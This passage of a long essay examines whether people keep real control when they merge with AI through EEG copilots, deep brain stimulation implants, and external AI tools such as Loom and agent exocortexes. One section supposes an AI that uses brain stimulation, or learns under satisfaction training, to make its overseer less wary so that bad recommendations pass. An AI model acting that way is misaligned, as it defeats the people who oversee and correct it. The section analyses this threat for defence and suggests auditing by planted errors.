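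Full automation was faster but succeeded slightly less often than shared autonomy, although with 15 pairs this could easily be chance. Douglas and colleagues blame the EEG. Under shared autonomy, users picked objects by looking at them, which is fairly reliable, and used EEG only to choose between two actions. Under full automation, they used EEG to choose the dish. In offline tests with two options, the decoder was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. They caution that full automation might have outperformed shared autonomy if it had used the eye tracker too.

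Users could also cancel a choice by clenching their jaw, and the robot then took the other option. The system detected clenching correctly 96 percent of the time. If the user always noticed a mistake in time, the final choice would be right in

0.59 × 0.96 + 0.41 × 0.96 = 96 percent

of cases. Replacing the EEG with a coin gives 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.96, which is also 96 percent. With two options, a reliable veto is as good as a free choice, and the brain signal only saves some clenching. In practice users did worse than this. If all four choices had to be right, success in 10 of 15 pairs means that about 90 percent of the individual choices were. That is still far better than 59 percent, and the jaw may deserve much of the credit. A veto is worth less when there are many options, because rejecting one leaves the machine to pick among the rest.

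### Wristbands, silent speech and headphones

The jaw worked better than the brain as a source of signals because muscle signals are much stronger and don't have to pass through the skull. Several wearable devices use muscle signals. The wristband Meta sells with its smart glasses, for example, detects electrical activity in the muscles that move the fingers, so a slight pinch can act as a click. Silent-speech wearables such as AlterEgo, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, detect faint activity in the face and jaw muscles when a person forms words without saying them aloud.

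A clearer signal leaves the machine less to guess. Most passing thoughts also never reach the muscles, so an interface that reads muscle signals doesn't pick them up. Eye movements have a similar advantage. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven volunteers wore a motorised arm support that helped them drink from a cup, and they signalled it to start each stage. Three-quarters of the stages began within 1.9 seconds when they used eye movements and within 4.1 seconds when they used EEG.

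These devices need working muscles, so they cannot help some people with paralysis. They probably leave other users with more control than an EEG headset does, though they are more like a better keyboard than a merger with AI.

Some EEG wearables monitor the user but take no commands. Neurable's headphones, for example, use 12 sensors to track focus and fatigue, according to *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026). The user still makes all the decisions but can't easily check the reading, so someone who feels alert but sees a low score has to decide which to believe.

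### Reading the brain with ultrasound

Ultrasound might reduce guesswork by giving a sharper picture of brain activity. Active neurons draw more blood, and sound waves scatter off the moving red blood cells, so a scanner can map activity by tracking blood flow. Zhang (2026) writes in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* that the effects of long-term exposure to ultrasound are not yet clear.

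The skull is the main practical obstacle. Aleph acknowledges that the impressive results of recent years came from studies in which part of the skull was missing. It has imaged blood vessels through an intact skull, which is a step towards reading brain activity, but this imaging does not decode that activity. Constantin reported that Bridge Neurotech will license ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network for its planned device.

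Speed is a more basic limit. A scanner can take several pictures a second, but blood flow lags behind the neurons by one to two seconds. The UCLA arm moved at up to 5 centimetres a second, so it could travel 5 to 10 centimetres before an ultrasound reading showed that the user wanted to stop. It grasped anything within 2.54 centimetres. Better hardware won't remove this delay, because it comes from the body. Ultrasound may therefore suit choosing a goal better than steering towards it, and a machine would still have to carry out the movement. (Ultrasound can also alter brain activity, which raises separate problems.)

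### What taking it off is worth

A person who stops trusting a headset can take it off, whereas removing an implant takes another operation. Headset users can also switch to a competitor's product or wait for a better one. This makes it easier to refuse the technology altogether and gives manufacturers a reason to keep users satisfied.

A noninvasive interface does much less to help the user control each action than to help them stop the device. Taking off the cap would have stopped the UCLA arm, but it would not have made the arm pick up the right block. Users may also lose a lot by refusing the copilot's help. The paralysed participant had working hands and could have removed the cap and moved the blocks himself. The people who most need a robotic arm can do neither, so someone else has to take off their headset. If a user succeeds in 0 of 32 attempts without the copilot, refusing its help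 means giving up the arm.

An implant's clearer signal allows a smaller α, but Lee and colleagues note that copilots could improve implants too. A manufacturer might still choose a large α because it makes the product faster, and an implant with heavy assistance could leave its user with less control than a good wristband.

Wearables may also receive less scrutiny. *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery* (Constantin, 2026) describes scalp-worn devices as easier to scale than implants and much harder to regulate. If a headband is sold as a consumer product, regulators may never check how much of each action its software supplies.

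Being able to take a device off probably matters more than having a large share of each action (a large α) to a healthy person who uses it for an hour a day. That share matters more to someone who depends on a device from morning to night, and a good implant may leave them with more control despite the surgery.

Designers could let users of either kind of interface set α. Collier and colleagues gave their participants a dial for this, which started each trial at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or close to 0.5 in 54 percent of the 192 trials, and in two-thirds of them the participant didn't touch the dial while the arm was moving. Some participants may have wanted an even split, but many probably just accepted the setting they were given, so a manufacturer's default would often determine how much control users had.

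## What changes when a device can also alter brain activity?

A user can tell when a speech implant prints the wrong sentence because he still knows what he meant. Brain stimulation can take away that ability. A device that changes what people want may also change whether they mind the change, so their approval afterwards is weak evidence that they are in control. Of the four conditions for real control, stimulation most directly threatens the fourth, that the system did not produce the preferences the person acts on.

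### Electrodes and ultrasound

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon passes thin wires tipped with electrodes into a structure deep in the brain. A generator under the skin, usually in the chest, sends electrical pulses through the wires, often more than 100 a second. The pulses change how nearby neurons fire, and the effects spread to connected brain regions. Doctors use DBS mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Specialists at a 2025 meeting estimated that surgeons had implanted at least 300,000 DBS devices, according to Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*.

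Focused ultrasound works without wires, using transducers outside the head to send sound waves that meet at one point in the brain. At low intensity, the pressure there can make neurons more or less active. Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound to read brain activity, but with different settings ultrasound can also alter it. Most of what researchers know about changes in mood and personality from brain stimulation comes from implanted electrodes, because many people have lived with them for years.

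Stimulating the same circuit can affect two people in opposite ways. Fleeting and colleagues describe research by Michael Fox's team in which electrodes connected to a memory circuit were associated with mental decline in patients under 65 and improvement in patients over 65. More worryingly, in preliminary results for a circuit involved in depression, stimulation relieved severely depressed people, but people who had not been depressed became depressed. So a healthy person who wants to merge with AI can't assume that stimulation would affect them as it affects patients.

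### Closing the loop

Conventional DBS delivers the same stimulation all day. Closed-loop stimulation records brain activity, estimates the patient's state from it and adjusts the current. In Parkinson's disease, the usual signal is the beta rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. The rhythm tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. One version of the device compares it with two thresholds:

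- If beta is above the upper threshold, increase the current.
- If beta is below the lower threshold, reduce the current.
- If beta is between the two, leave the current alone.

In the ADAPT-PD trial, adaptive stimulation gave patients more time with good control of their movements than constant stimulation did, and used 15 percent less electrical energy. The patients knew when their stimulation was adaptive, which may have influenced their reports. Closed-loop devices for epilepsy have a longer record. Among 324 patients who had one, seizures fell by a median of 82 percent after three years.

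These patients agree to the treatment but don't control each pulse. Those with a tremor lose very little by this, because they want steady hands all day and can see whether they have them. The estimate can still be wrong, because the device measures beta activity, not stiffness. Beta activity falls during sleep and drifts over weeks for unknown reasons. In a group of eight patients, doctors needed an average of seven sessions to get the settings right.

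Mood is a harder case. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses an imagined patient, Cora, whose implant detects signs of depression and treats them automatically. If Cora goes to a funeral, the device can record her brain activity but has no information about the funeral, so it may treat her grief as a relapse. It could ask her before each adjustment, but Richter concedes that this would be impractical several times a day. He suggests an off switch for such occasions. That would help if Cora used it beforehand, but once the device had improved her mood, she might see no reason to turn it off.

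Researchers have already built a system that monitors brain activity during a decision and stimulates the brain in response. Valerie Voon's team, whose work Fleeting and colleagues also describe, recorded from the brains of Parkinson's patients while they bet on a card game. A brain rhythm called theta predicted how risky a patient's choice would be while the patient was still deciding. The team then programmed a device to deliver one second of stimulation whenever theta rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. Nine patients took fewer risks with this device than with no stimulation. The comparison doesn't show that the timing mattered, because stimulation at a fixed point in each decision had also reduced betting in an earlier experiment. But the device did change what patients chose without giving them any new information about the cards.

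### A man in two states of mind

Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, reported the case philosophers discuss most. A 62-year-old Dutch man became manic three years after receiving deep brain stimulation (DBS) for advanced Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms left him bedridden. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

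The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only in that state. He chose the stimulation and entered the ward under a legal commitment order, as he had wished.

He might have given the same answer while manic, but the stimulation would then have helped produce the preference that kept it going, so asking him would not have been a check on the device. With the stimulation off, he could weigh the two lives without its influence. His decision meets the four conditions fairly well. The outcome depended on it, and he knew something about both states because he had lived in them. If he had refused, he would have lost his mobility, but his illness would have caused that loss.

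The philosopher Walter Glannon sees a paradox in the case, because the man used his autonomy to consent to a treatment that took it away. Once manic, he could no longer competently reconsider, much like someone who hands their decisions to an AI and cannot take them back. He was better off in one respect, because his doctors could turn the stimulation down and ask him again. Doing this for one day a year would leave him in bed, which would be unpleasant, but it would give him a regular chance to change his mind.

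Another philosopher, Felicitas Kraemer, suggests he may have chosen stimulation because he felt more authentic with it. Richter objects that this is speculation, since nobody published the man's own account of his reasons. He may have chosen it simply so that he could walk.

Asking people what they want while stimulation is off works only if its effects stop when the current does, and sometimes they persist. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder whose mania continued long after doctors switched the device off. The best evidence of what such a patient wanted without the device may be what they said before the operation.

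### How often people feel changed

In a 2006 interview study by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, statements from Parkinson's patients included "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll." *Becoming more oneself?* reports that 6 of the study's 29 patients reflected on how the device related to their body, and 3 had difficulty accepting it. One of the three overcame this by making an artwork from her chest X-ray. With so few patients, 3 in 29 is compatible with a true rate of difficulty accepting the device of about 2 to 27 percent.

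The OCD patients described in the same paper did not feel alienated by the device. One compared it to an artificial hip, which people forget they have. Most of the 42 Parkinson's patients in another study seldom thought about the implant. Fleeting and colleagues add that some Parkinson's patients felt DBS had restored parts of their identity that mattered to them, a benefit that standard outcome measures miss. Richter reports that the bioethicist Robyn Bluhm and colleagues have criticised philosophers for concentrating on extreme cases and would prefer to study the more ordinary adjustments that patients make.

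Part of this dispute comes from researchers counting different things. A patient may dislike having a device in their body without any change in personality, or may feel well even though their personality has changed. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) points out that patients may not notice their own estrangement. Interviews with patients alone would miss such cases, so researchers also need to ask families and compare behaviour before and after surgery. For example, others could see the Dutch man's debts whether or not he felt different. Even so, the evidence suggests that most patients do not feel that DBS has made them someone else.

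In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (2017), Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert argue that a changed identity is not bad in itself. Divorce and bereavement also force people to revise their idea of who they are. In their view, the ethical question is whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating.

That test is too weak on its own, because Beth, whose manipulators gave her new values, would also pass it. It also helps to ask whether the person wanted the change beforehand. Someone with OCD who seeks an operation to be free of compulsions, and afterwards no longer wants to wash their hands for hours, has the preferences they asked for, but nobody asks for megalomania. Even a welcome change matters most when the person has to judge the device itself. A patient whose mood depends on a stimulator can choose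 a new flat as well as anyone, but cannot independently judge whether to turn the stimulator up.

Leentjens and colleagues also note that patients have less control over DBS than over other treatments. They can skip a pill or ignore a therapist's advice, but they largely depend on a doctor to change the stimulator's settings.

### When the maker disappears

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of NeuroVista's brain implant in 2010, when she was 49. The implant monitored her brain for activity that tends to come before a seizure and sent a warning to a handheld device, which gave her time to take a drug. It did not stimulate her brain. She had about three seizures a month before the two-year trial and none during it, according to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*.

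Leggett came to feel that she and the device were one. Gilbert and colleagues, who interviewed six of the trial's fifteen participants, quote a woman whose words closely match hers. She said the device "was me, it became me", and with it "I found myself". Four of the six felt more in control of their lives. But another participant, who had never thought of herself as an epileptic, said her device was "always beeping and always red". She felt that she had no control and became depressed.

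*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reported that in 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her NeuroVista had run out of money and the device would have to come out. The device's battery was built to last three years. She tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it. She was the last participant to give hers up, and her seizures returned. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and others interviewed her over six years for *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) and found that the harm from the removal persisted.

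The device had in a sense produced her wish to keep it, but it did so by stopping her seizures, which she could count for herself. She therefore wanted it for a good reason, unlike a manic patient who approves of his mania. She lacked control because her choice made no difference to whether she kept the device. Someone who merged with an AI would be in a similar position if the company running the AI could withdraw it.

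Trial participants normally agree in advance that doctors will remove the device. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, accept that this consent can be valid when given but doubt that it should be decisive years later. Nobody can know beforehand what it is like to depend on an implant and then lose it. Zhao and Lin propose asking participants again at intervals and treating a decision to leave the research as separate from consent to removal.

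Permission to keep a device is of little use if nobody maintains it. Fleeting and colleagues warn that when a trial ends, insurers may refuse to pay for an experimental device, and its maker may stop producing compatible parts or software. In an American survey they cite, 77 percent of respondents disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for upkeep. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, identify a regulatory gap over what sponsors and researchers owe these patients. One way to fill it would be to make companies pay into a fund before the first operation, so that money would still be available if a company went bankrupt.

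### Could an AI take over a person through an implant?

The safety argument against write access starts from the idea that a human check on an AI works only if the AI can't alter the person doing the checking. People can resist even skilful persuasion to some extent by rereading a message, asking a colleague or leaving the room. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have much less control over stimulation, because it bypasses the senses and the usual processing of sensory information. An AI that controlled the stimulation could therefore weaken the check without having to persuade the person.

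The Dutch case and the card game support the claim that stimulation can change judgment. But both involved broad shifts in mood or caution. Nobody has shown that electrodes can create a specific belief, such as that a certain plan is safe.

Stimulation that broadly shifts a person's mood might be enough to weaken her oversight of an AI. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are bad, and normally catches 8. Stimulation makes her relaxed and a little less wary, so she catches only 5 and thinks the system has improved. Three more bad recommendations go through, but her employer would hardly notice, because her rejection rate falls only from 0.8 to 0.5 percent.

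The AI could do this without hostile goals. If engineers trained it to get high satisfaction ratings, it could raise them by serving her better or by making her easier to satisfy. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) raise a similar worry about systems that optimize for speed or engagement and learn to nudge a user's mood. An auditor could check for the problem by planting errors and comparing how many the user catches with the stimulation on and off, provided its effects wear off.

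The argument explains well what would go wrong if a capable AI had free use of a stimulator, but it doesn't show that today's patients are in this danger, since their devices follow simple rules within limits that doctors set. Wireless implants also need protection against hackers, who might steal data or change the stimulation.

### Read-only and limited devices

The simplest safeguard is to build devices that only read brain activity, as speech and cursor-control implants already do. A read-only device can still affect its user, as NeuroVista's did when its warnings made one woman depressed. But it can influence people only through their eyes and ears, so they can resist it in a way that a patient can't resist a pulse to the subthalamic nucleus. Another participant in the same trial said, "I just ignore [the BCI] anyway".

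However, "read-only" has to describe the whole system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two consumer headbands, from FRENZ and Elemind, that monitor EEG during sleep and play sounds to influence brain activity. This creates a closed loop without sending any current into the brain. An AI that reads a person's reactions and also chooses what appears on their screen would create a similar loop, although the person would be awake and able to notice it.

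Devices that need to alter brain activity can have tight limits. The first defibrillator designed for bystanders is a useful model, because separate hardware capped the energy it could deliver regardless of its software. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay hosted by MIT, recommends that manufacturers log every software update and make it reversible, so that a patient can go back to settings that worked. It also recommends that devices fall back on conventional stimulation if the adaptive software fails.

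Limits have to cover the current, which part of the brain a device stimulates, for what purpose, and who can change the rules. Capping the current alone isn't enough, because the card-game device used one-second bursts at an ordinary frequency, and the Dutch man had no setting that was both safe for his mind and adequate for his body. A tremor device that meets all these limits seems compatible with real control.

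Musk's third layer would not meet limits strict enough to keep a person's judgment independent. It is supposed to give people thoughts on all sorts of subjects that feel like their own, which requires altering activity in the parts of the brain used for thinking. A device that met the limits could still be useful for medical treatment or for sending input to a computer, but it would achieve little of the merger he describes.

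### Protecting data and protecting choice

Laws on neural data mostly regulate who can collect and share it. California, for example, classifies it as sensitive personal information. Such a law might stop a company from selling recordings of Cora's moods, but it would not stop her implant from using the same recordings to cheer her up at a funeral, since the data would never leave her body.

Other rules come closer to protecting choice. Chile's constitution and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights both protect mental integrity, though Bublitz and colleagues note that the precise scope of the right is still unclear. The EU also puts noninvasive brain stimulators sold for non-medical use in its highest risk class for devices and requires their makers to reduce psychological risks. When Bublitz and colleagues surveyed the law in October 2025, the EU had postponed rules for non-medical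 implants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had not regulated non-medical neurotechnology. The researchers knew of no country with special rules for non-medical devices that only read the brain.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the first global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers mental integrity and cognitive liberty, roughly the freedom to decide what happens in one's own mind, but it does not bind governments. China has issued three sets of ethics guidelines since 2024 that cover privacy, autonomy and the review of clinical research. Zhao and Lin find that these guidelines do not fully address participants who agree to have an implant removed but then come to depend on it.

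Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to go further and make the AI in a BCI a fiduciary. Fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, are legally required to put their clients' interests before their own. The AI would owe its user loyalty, care and confidentiality, and a separate "guardian" model would enforce these duties. Suppose an implant detects that a paralysed man's brain is preparing to reach for a cup before he is aware of deciding to. The guardian would let the device get ready but stop it from moving the arm until he consciously intended the movement.

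This proposal deals directly with influence, which data laws mostly miss. Its main difficulty is that someone has to decide what the user's interests are. A guardian might decide that Cora is better off cheerful at the funeral and override her wishes while remaining loyal to her welfare. Bhattacharjee and colleagues include respect for autonomy in the duty of care, but the user can't see whether the guardian is respecting her autonomy, since the guardian is also an AI. Outside auditors would have to test the guardian, and the company would have to be legally liable for its actions.

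Bublitz and colleagues propose a moratorium on sales of non-medical implants until each passes a "Mental Impact Assessment", which would look for subtle effects on thought and feeling under realistic use. They would ban such implants for children. Strict rules can block valuable work. *Neurorights in the Constitution* describes how Chilean ethics committees, applying consent laws, stopped researchers from collecting data and blood samples from hantavirus patients who were temporarily unable to consent. An appeal overturned the decision. The moratorium would avoid much of this problem because it exempts medical devices.

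| Measure | Status | What it does for data | What it does for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | In force | Treats neural data as sensitive | Nothing directly |
| Mental integrity in Chile's constitution and the EU Charter | In force; scope unsettled | Some protection, depending on interpretation | Protects the mind from interference in principle |
| EU device rules | In force for noninvasive stimulators | Left to privacy law | Require makers to reduce psychological risks |
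| UNESCO's recommendation | Adopted; not binding | Sets principles | Sets principles |
| Fiduciary duties for AI | Proposed | Confidentiality | Loyalty and care |
| Moratorium and Mental Impact Assessment | Proposed | Left to separate privacy assessments | Keep untested implants off the market |
| Fresh consent before removal | Proposed | Nothing | Lets people reconsider giving up a device |

Patients could also leave instructions before surgery about which changes they would accept. Richter thinks such instructions could help when someone falls into an untreatable manic state and can no longer decide. But if only the patient's personality has changed, he thinks removing the implant would be far too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this beforehand. The person who wrote the instructions and the person who now objects to them would both have a claim to decide. Doctors could often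 make the choice easier by turning the stimulation down for a while and asking the patient again.

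## Do external AI tools extend a person's judgment or replace it?

People can also combine their thinking with AI without any device that touches the brain. An exocortex is a set of external AI tools that a person directs. It can influence its user only through what they see and hear, and they can close it at any time, which seems to favour human control. But a tool works as part of someone's thinking only if they trust it enough not to question every result, and if they never question the results, they aren't judging them.

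### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that tools can be part of the mind comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the museum's address, on 53rd Street, in his notebook and walks there. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and does the same. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

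Clark and Chalmers's general rule, now called the parity principle, is that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head. In the computer game Tetris, for example, players can turn a falling shape by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to choose the button, or turn it in their heads, which takes about 1,000. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking, so Clark and Chalmers count the button press as thinking too.

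They don't count every tool. Otto's notebook has four features that support their claim:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically believes what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary. They asked whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open.

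An AI assistant on a phone can easily have the first three features for someone who trusts it. It usually lacks the fourth, because its answers are new to the user. Otto can safely believe his notebook without checking it because he checked each entry when he wrote it, but someone who trusts a chatbot as automatically never checks its answers at all. The fourth feature therefore matters most for control, although it is the one Clark and Chalmers were most willing to drop. Without it, a tool could qualify as part of a person's mind and still leave them unable to judge its answers.

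A defender of parity could reply that people also believe their own memories automatically, even though memory is often wrong. But no company can update Inga's memory overnight, or profit from doing so. And a person who merges with an AI to keep it under human control is supposed to act as a check on the AI, which Inga isn't expected to do for her memory.

The extended-mind view gives users one strong protection against tampering with their tools. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that secretly altered a man's AI assistant would be doing something close to altering his memory.

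### Treating AI as part of the self

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark wrote that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* traces the habit to ancestors who counted with notches carved into bone. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), Clark said he expected people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, provided its information was properly integrated with what the brain already knows. According to New Scientist, he doesn't think relying on such tools is good or bad in itself, but he worries that people will become vulnerable if the services go down.

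Clark is right that people have always thought with tools, but a lot depends on what "properly integrated" means. An experienced carpenter trusts her saw and knows which cuts it will spoil. People can learn the weaknesses of a notebook or a calculator in the same way. An AI system's weaknesses are harder to learn, because it can write just as fluently when it is wrong, and the next version may make different mistakes.

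Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further than Clark and propose that designers treat AI as part of the user's self. They argue that outside control comes too late when AI filters what people notice and frames their options before they begin to deliberate. They want the person and the AI to regulate each other instead. People would keep responsibility for goals, values and interpretation, while the AI would find patterns, combine information and work through alternatives.

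Their practical measures are modest. An AI system should justify its claims, signal its uncertainty, show where information came from and let users compare several sources. It should also prompt users to verify its claims when the stakes are high, and let them see what it is paying attention to. All of these would help users judge, but some would help much more than others. Cited sources help more than the AI's justifications of its own answers, because a user who opens a source gets evidence from outside the system.

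None of these measures depends on the idea that AI is part of the self, since a newspaper editor expects much the same from her reporters. Treating AI as part of the self may even weaken human control, because the paper's glossary describes co-regulation as an arrangement where "neither party fully controls" what the pair ends up believing. People's incomplete control over their own beliefs is a poor reason to share that control with a company's product.

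Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest two ways to measure how closely a person and an AI have become joined. One is the mutual information between their decisions, which is how much knowing one party's decisions helps to predict the other's. This would be equally high whether the AI had learned to follow the person or the person had learned to follow the AI, so it can't show who is in charge. The other is how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. That would be more useful if researchers also had people answer similar questions without seeing any suggestions. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework directly.

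### Steering by selection

*Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as Janus, describes a way of working that keeps the person much more involved. Kees and Janus wanted to speed up AI safety research without building AI agents, which they considered dangerous. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023) explains that the idea was to use a language model's general intelligence while leaving agency to the human.

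They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to behave as assistants. Janus built a program called Loom for working with them. The user writes an opening, such as the start of a story, a manual or a discussion between researchers. The model produces several different continuations, and the user picks one, edits it if necessary and asks for more. Loom saves all the versions as a tree, so the user can return to an earlier point if a branch goes wrong. Janus generated from fewer than 5 to more than 100 continuations at a time, and usually made another choice within a paragraph. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

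Janus rarely wrote much by hand and claimed to be able to steer the text almost anywhere by selection alone. A single choice can't do this. Picking one of five continuations supplies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while a 100-word paragraph contains about 500 bits, at roughly one bit per character. But the choices accumulate. If Janus made four choices a page, a 300-page branch would contain

300 × 4 × 2.3 ≈ 2,800 bits

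of selection, about as much as 560 typed words. That is a small share of 300 pages, but it is a long set of instructions, and each one takes account of everything that came before.

Kees and Janus say that in this arrangement "the human is the only one steering", because a base model has no goals of its own and only predicts what text would come next. This overstates the user's control, because the model determines which continuations they can choose from. If none of the five continuations mentions a flaw in a safety proposal, the user would have to notice the omission and write about the flaw themselves. Selection also introduces bias. The most convincing of 100 paragraphs about a technical question may well be wrong, since the user picked it for being convincing. This matters less for exploring strange ideas, which is what Janus mostly used the models for.

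The fourth condition, that the system did not produce the user's preferences, might also not be met. Janus spent hours a day with GPT-3 and wrote that its questions and revelations "filled my mind even when I was away from the machine". If the machine's writing shapes a person's taste, someone who makes thousands of choices by that taste is less independent than the tree of choices suggests. People say similar things about novels, though, and Janus plainly valued the experience.

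The evidence for cyborgism is mostly the testimony of one enthusiast, Janus, who conceded that GPT-3 had not been a massive direct help with safety research and that the main benefit was learning how such models behave. The method may also work poorly with the chatbots most people use. Kees and Janus warned that training a model to be an assistant narrows the range of its replies and adds preferences that users can't see. If five replies say nearly the same thing, a person choosing among them adds almost no information.

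### A team of agents around one scientist

In *Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024), Yager, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, proposed surrounding each researcher with AI agents that communicate mostly with one another. The researcher would make fewer choices, but each is meant to matter more. Yager described six kinds of agent. One runs an experimental instrument, and another chooses which measurement to make next. The others explore data, combine results into a single model, search the literature and generate ideas.

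Suppose a materials scientist wants a polymer that conducts heat better. A literature agent finds a promising trend in published papers and passes it to an idea agent, which proposes a hypothesis. An experimental agent turns the hypothesis into a plan, which the scientist reads and approves. The agents then run the instrument, analyse the data and give her the result. She chose the goal, approved the plan and judged the outcome, while the agents did nearly everything in between.

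Yager calls the human "the locus of volition", meaning the one who decides, and some features of his design support this. The agents would write to each other in ordinary language, so the scientist could read any message and change it before another agent acted on it. At first she would also review every plan before the agents carried it out. But Yager expects people to leave more of the work unattended as the system becomes more reliable and they gain confidence in it. Only greater reliability is a good reason to do so, since confidence can grow without it.

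Yager points out that errors can build up along such a chain. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and mistakes are independent, a project of 100 steps will be free of mistakes only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A bad idea does little harm, because the scientist will probably notice it and move on. A subtle error in the data analysis is harder to detect and can invalidate everything that follows, so she should spend most of her checking time on the analysis.

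The interface raises the same problem as Otto's notebook. Yager distinguishes alerts that interrupt the user, information the user has to look for, and "ambient" information that appears quietly at the edge of their attention. He prefers ambient information because he wants the agents' suggestions to feel like the scientist's own intuition, which she "can trust (but will also verify)". These aims conflict, because people are more likely to verify a claim when they remember that it came from somewhere else. An exocortex could reduce the conflict by letting suggestions appear quietly but labelling each one with its source, so that the scientist could still tell a month later which ideas came from the agents.

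Yager argued for human judgment partly on the grounds that the models of 2024, he wrote, reasoned well below the level of human scientists. That reason has become weaker as models have improved. A scientist still has a better claim than her AI agents to decide which questions are worth answering, but we can no longer safely assume that she is better at judging the answers.

### From chess teams to controlled experiments

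In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers protected both players from tactical blunders, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament was open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* attributes success in freestyle tournaments to how teams worked with their computers, since neither the strongest players nor the strongest computers won. People called such teams "centaurs", after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth, and often presented them as the future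 of work.

The advantage did not last. Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them usually made the move worse. A simple model explains how this can happen even if the person remains as skilled as ever. Suppose a program makes a mistake on a fraction e of its moves. The human corrects a fraction c of these mistakes but also spoils a fraction f of the good moves. The human's contribution per move is

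e × c − (1 − e) × f.

If a human corrects half of a program's mistakes and spoils 1 percent of its good moves, the human helps only when the program errs on more than about 2 percent of its moves. At an error rate of 5 percent, the human prevents a net 1.6 or so mistakes per 100 moves, while at 1 percent the human adds a net half a mistake or so.

Experiments in other fields fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved on that better result when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of it when the AI outperformed people. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent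 and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. The combination also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creative tasks, such as writing.

Gutoreva and colleagues cite this meta-analysis in support of partnership, and say that combinations outperform humans or AI alone when designers allocate the work well. That describes the successful cases, but the average result was the opposite. They also describe a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues that helps explain the losses. People can rely on an AI system too much or too little overall, or rely on it the right amount but in the wrong cases. Telling the hotel reviewers to trust the AI more would address only the first problem.

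Newer publications report similarly mixed results. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* describes a study of 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, in which AI help improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave management consultants GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, they worked faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without AI. The experiment took place in 2023, and today's models might well solve that problem. But the consultants couldn't tell which kind of task they had, and a better model only changes which tasks it fails at.

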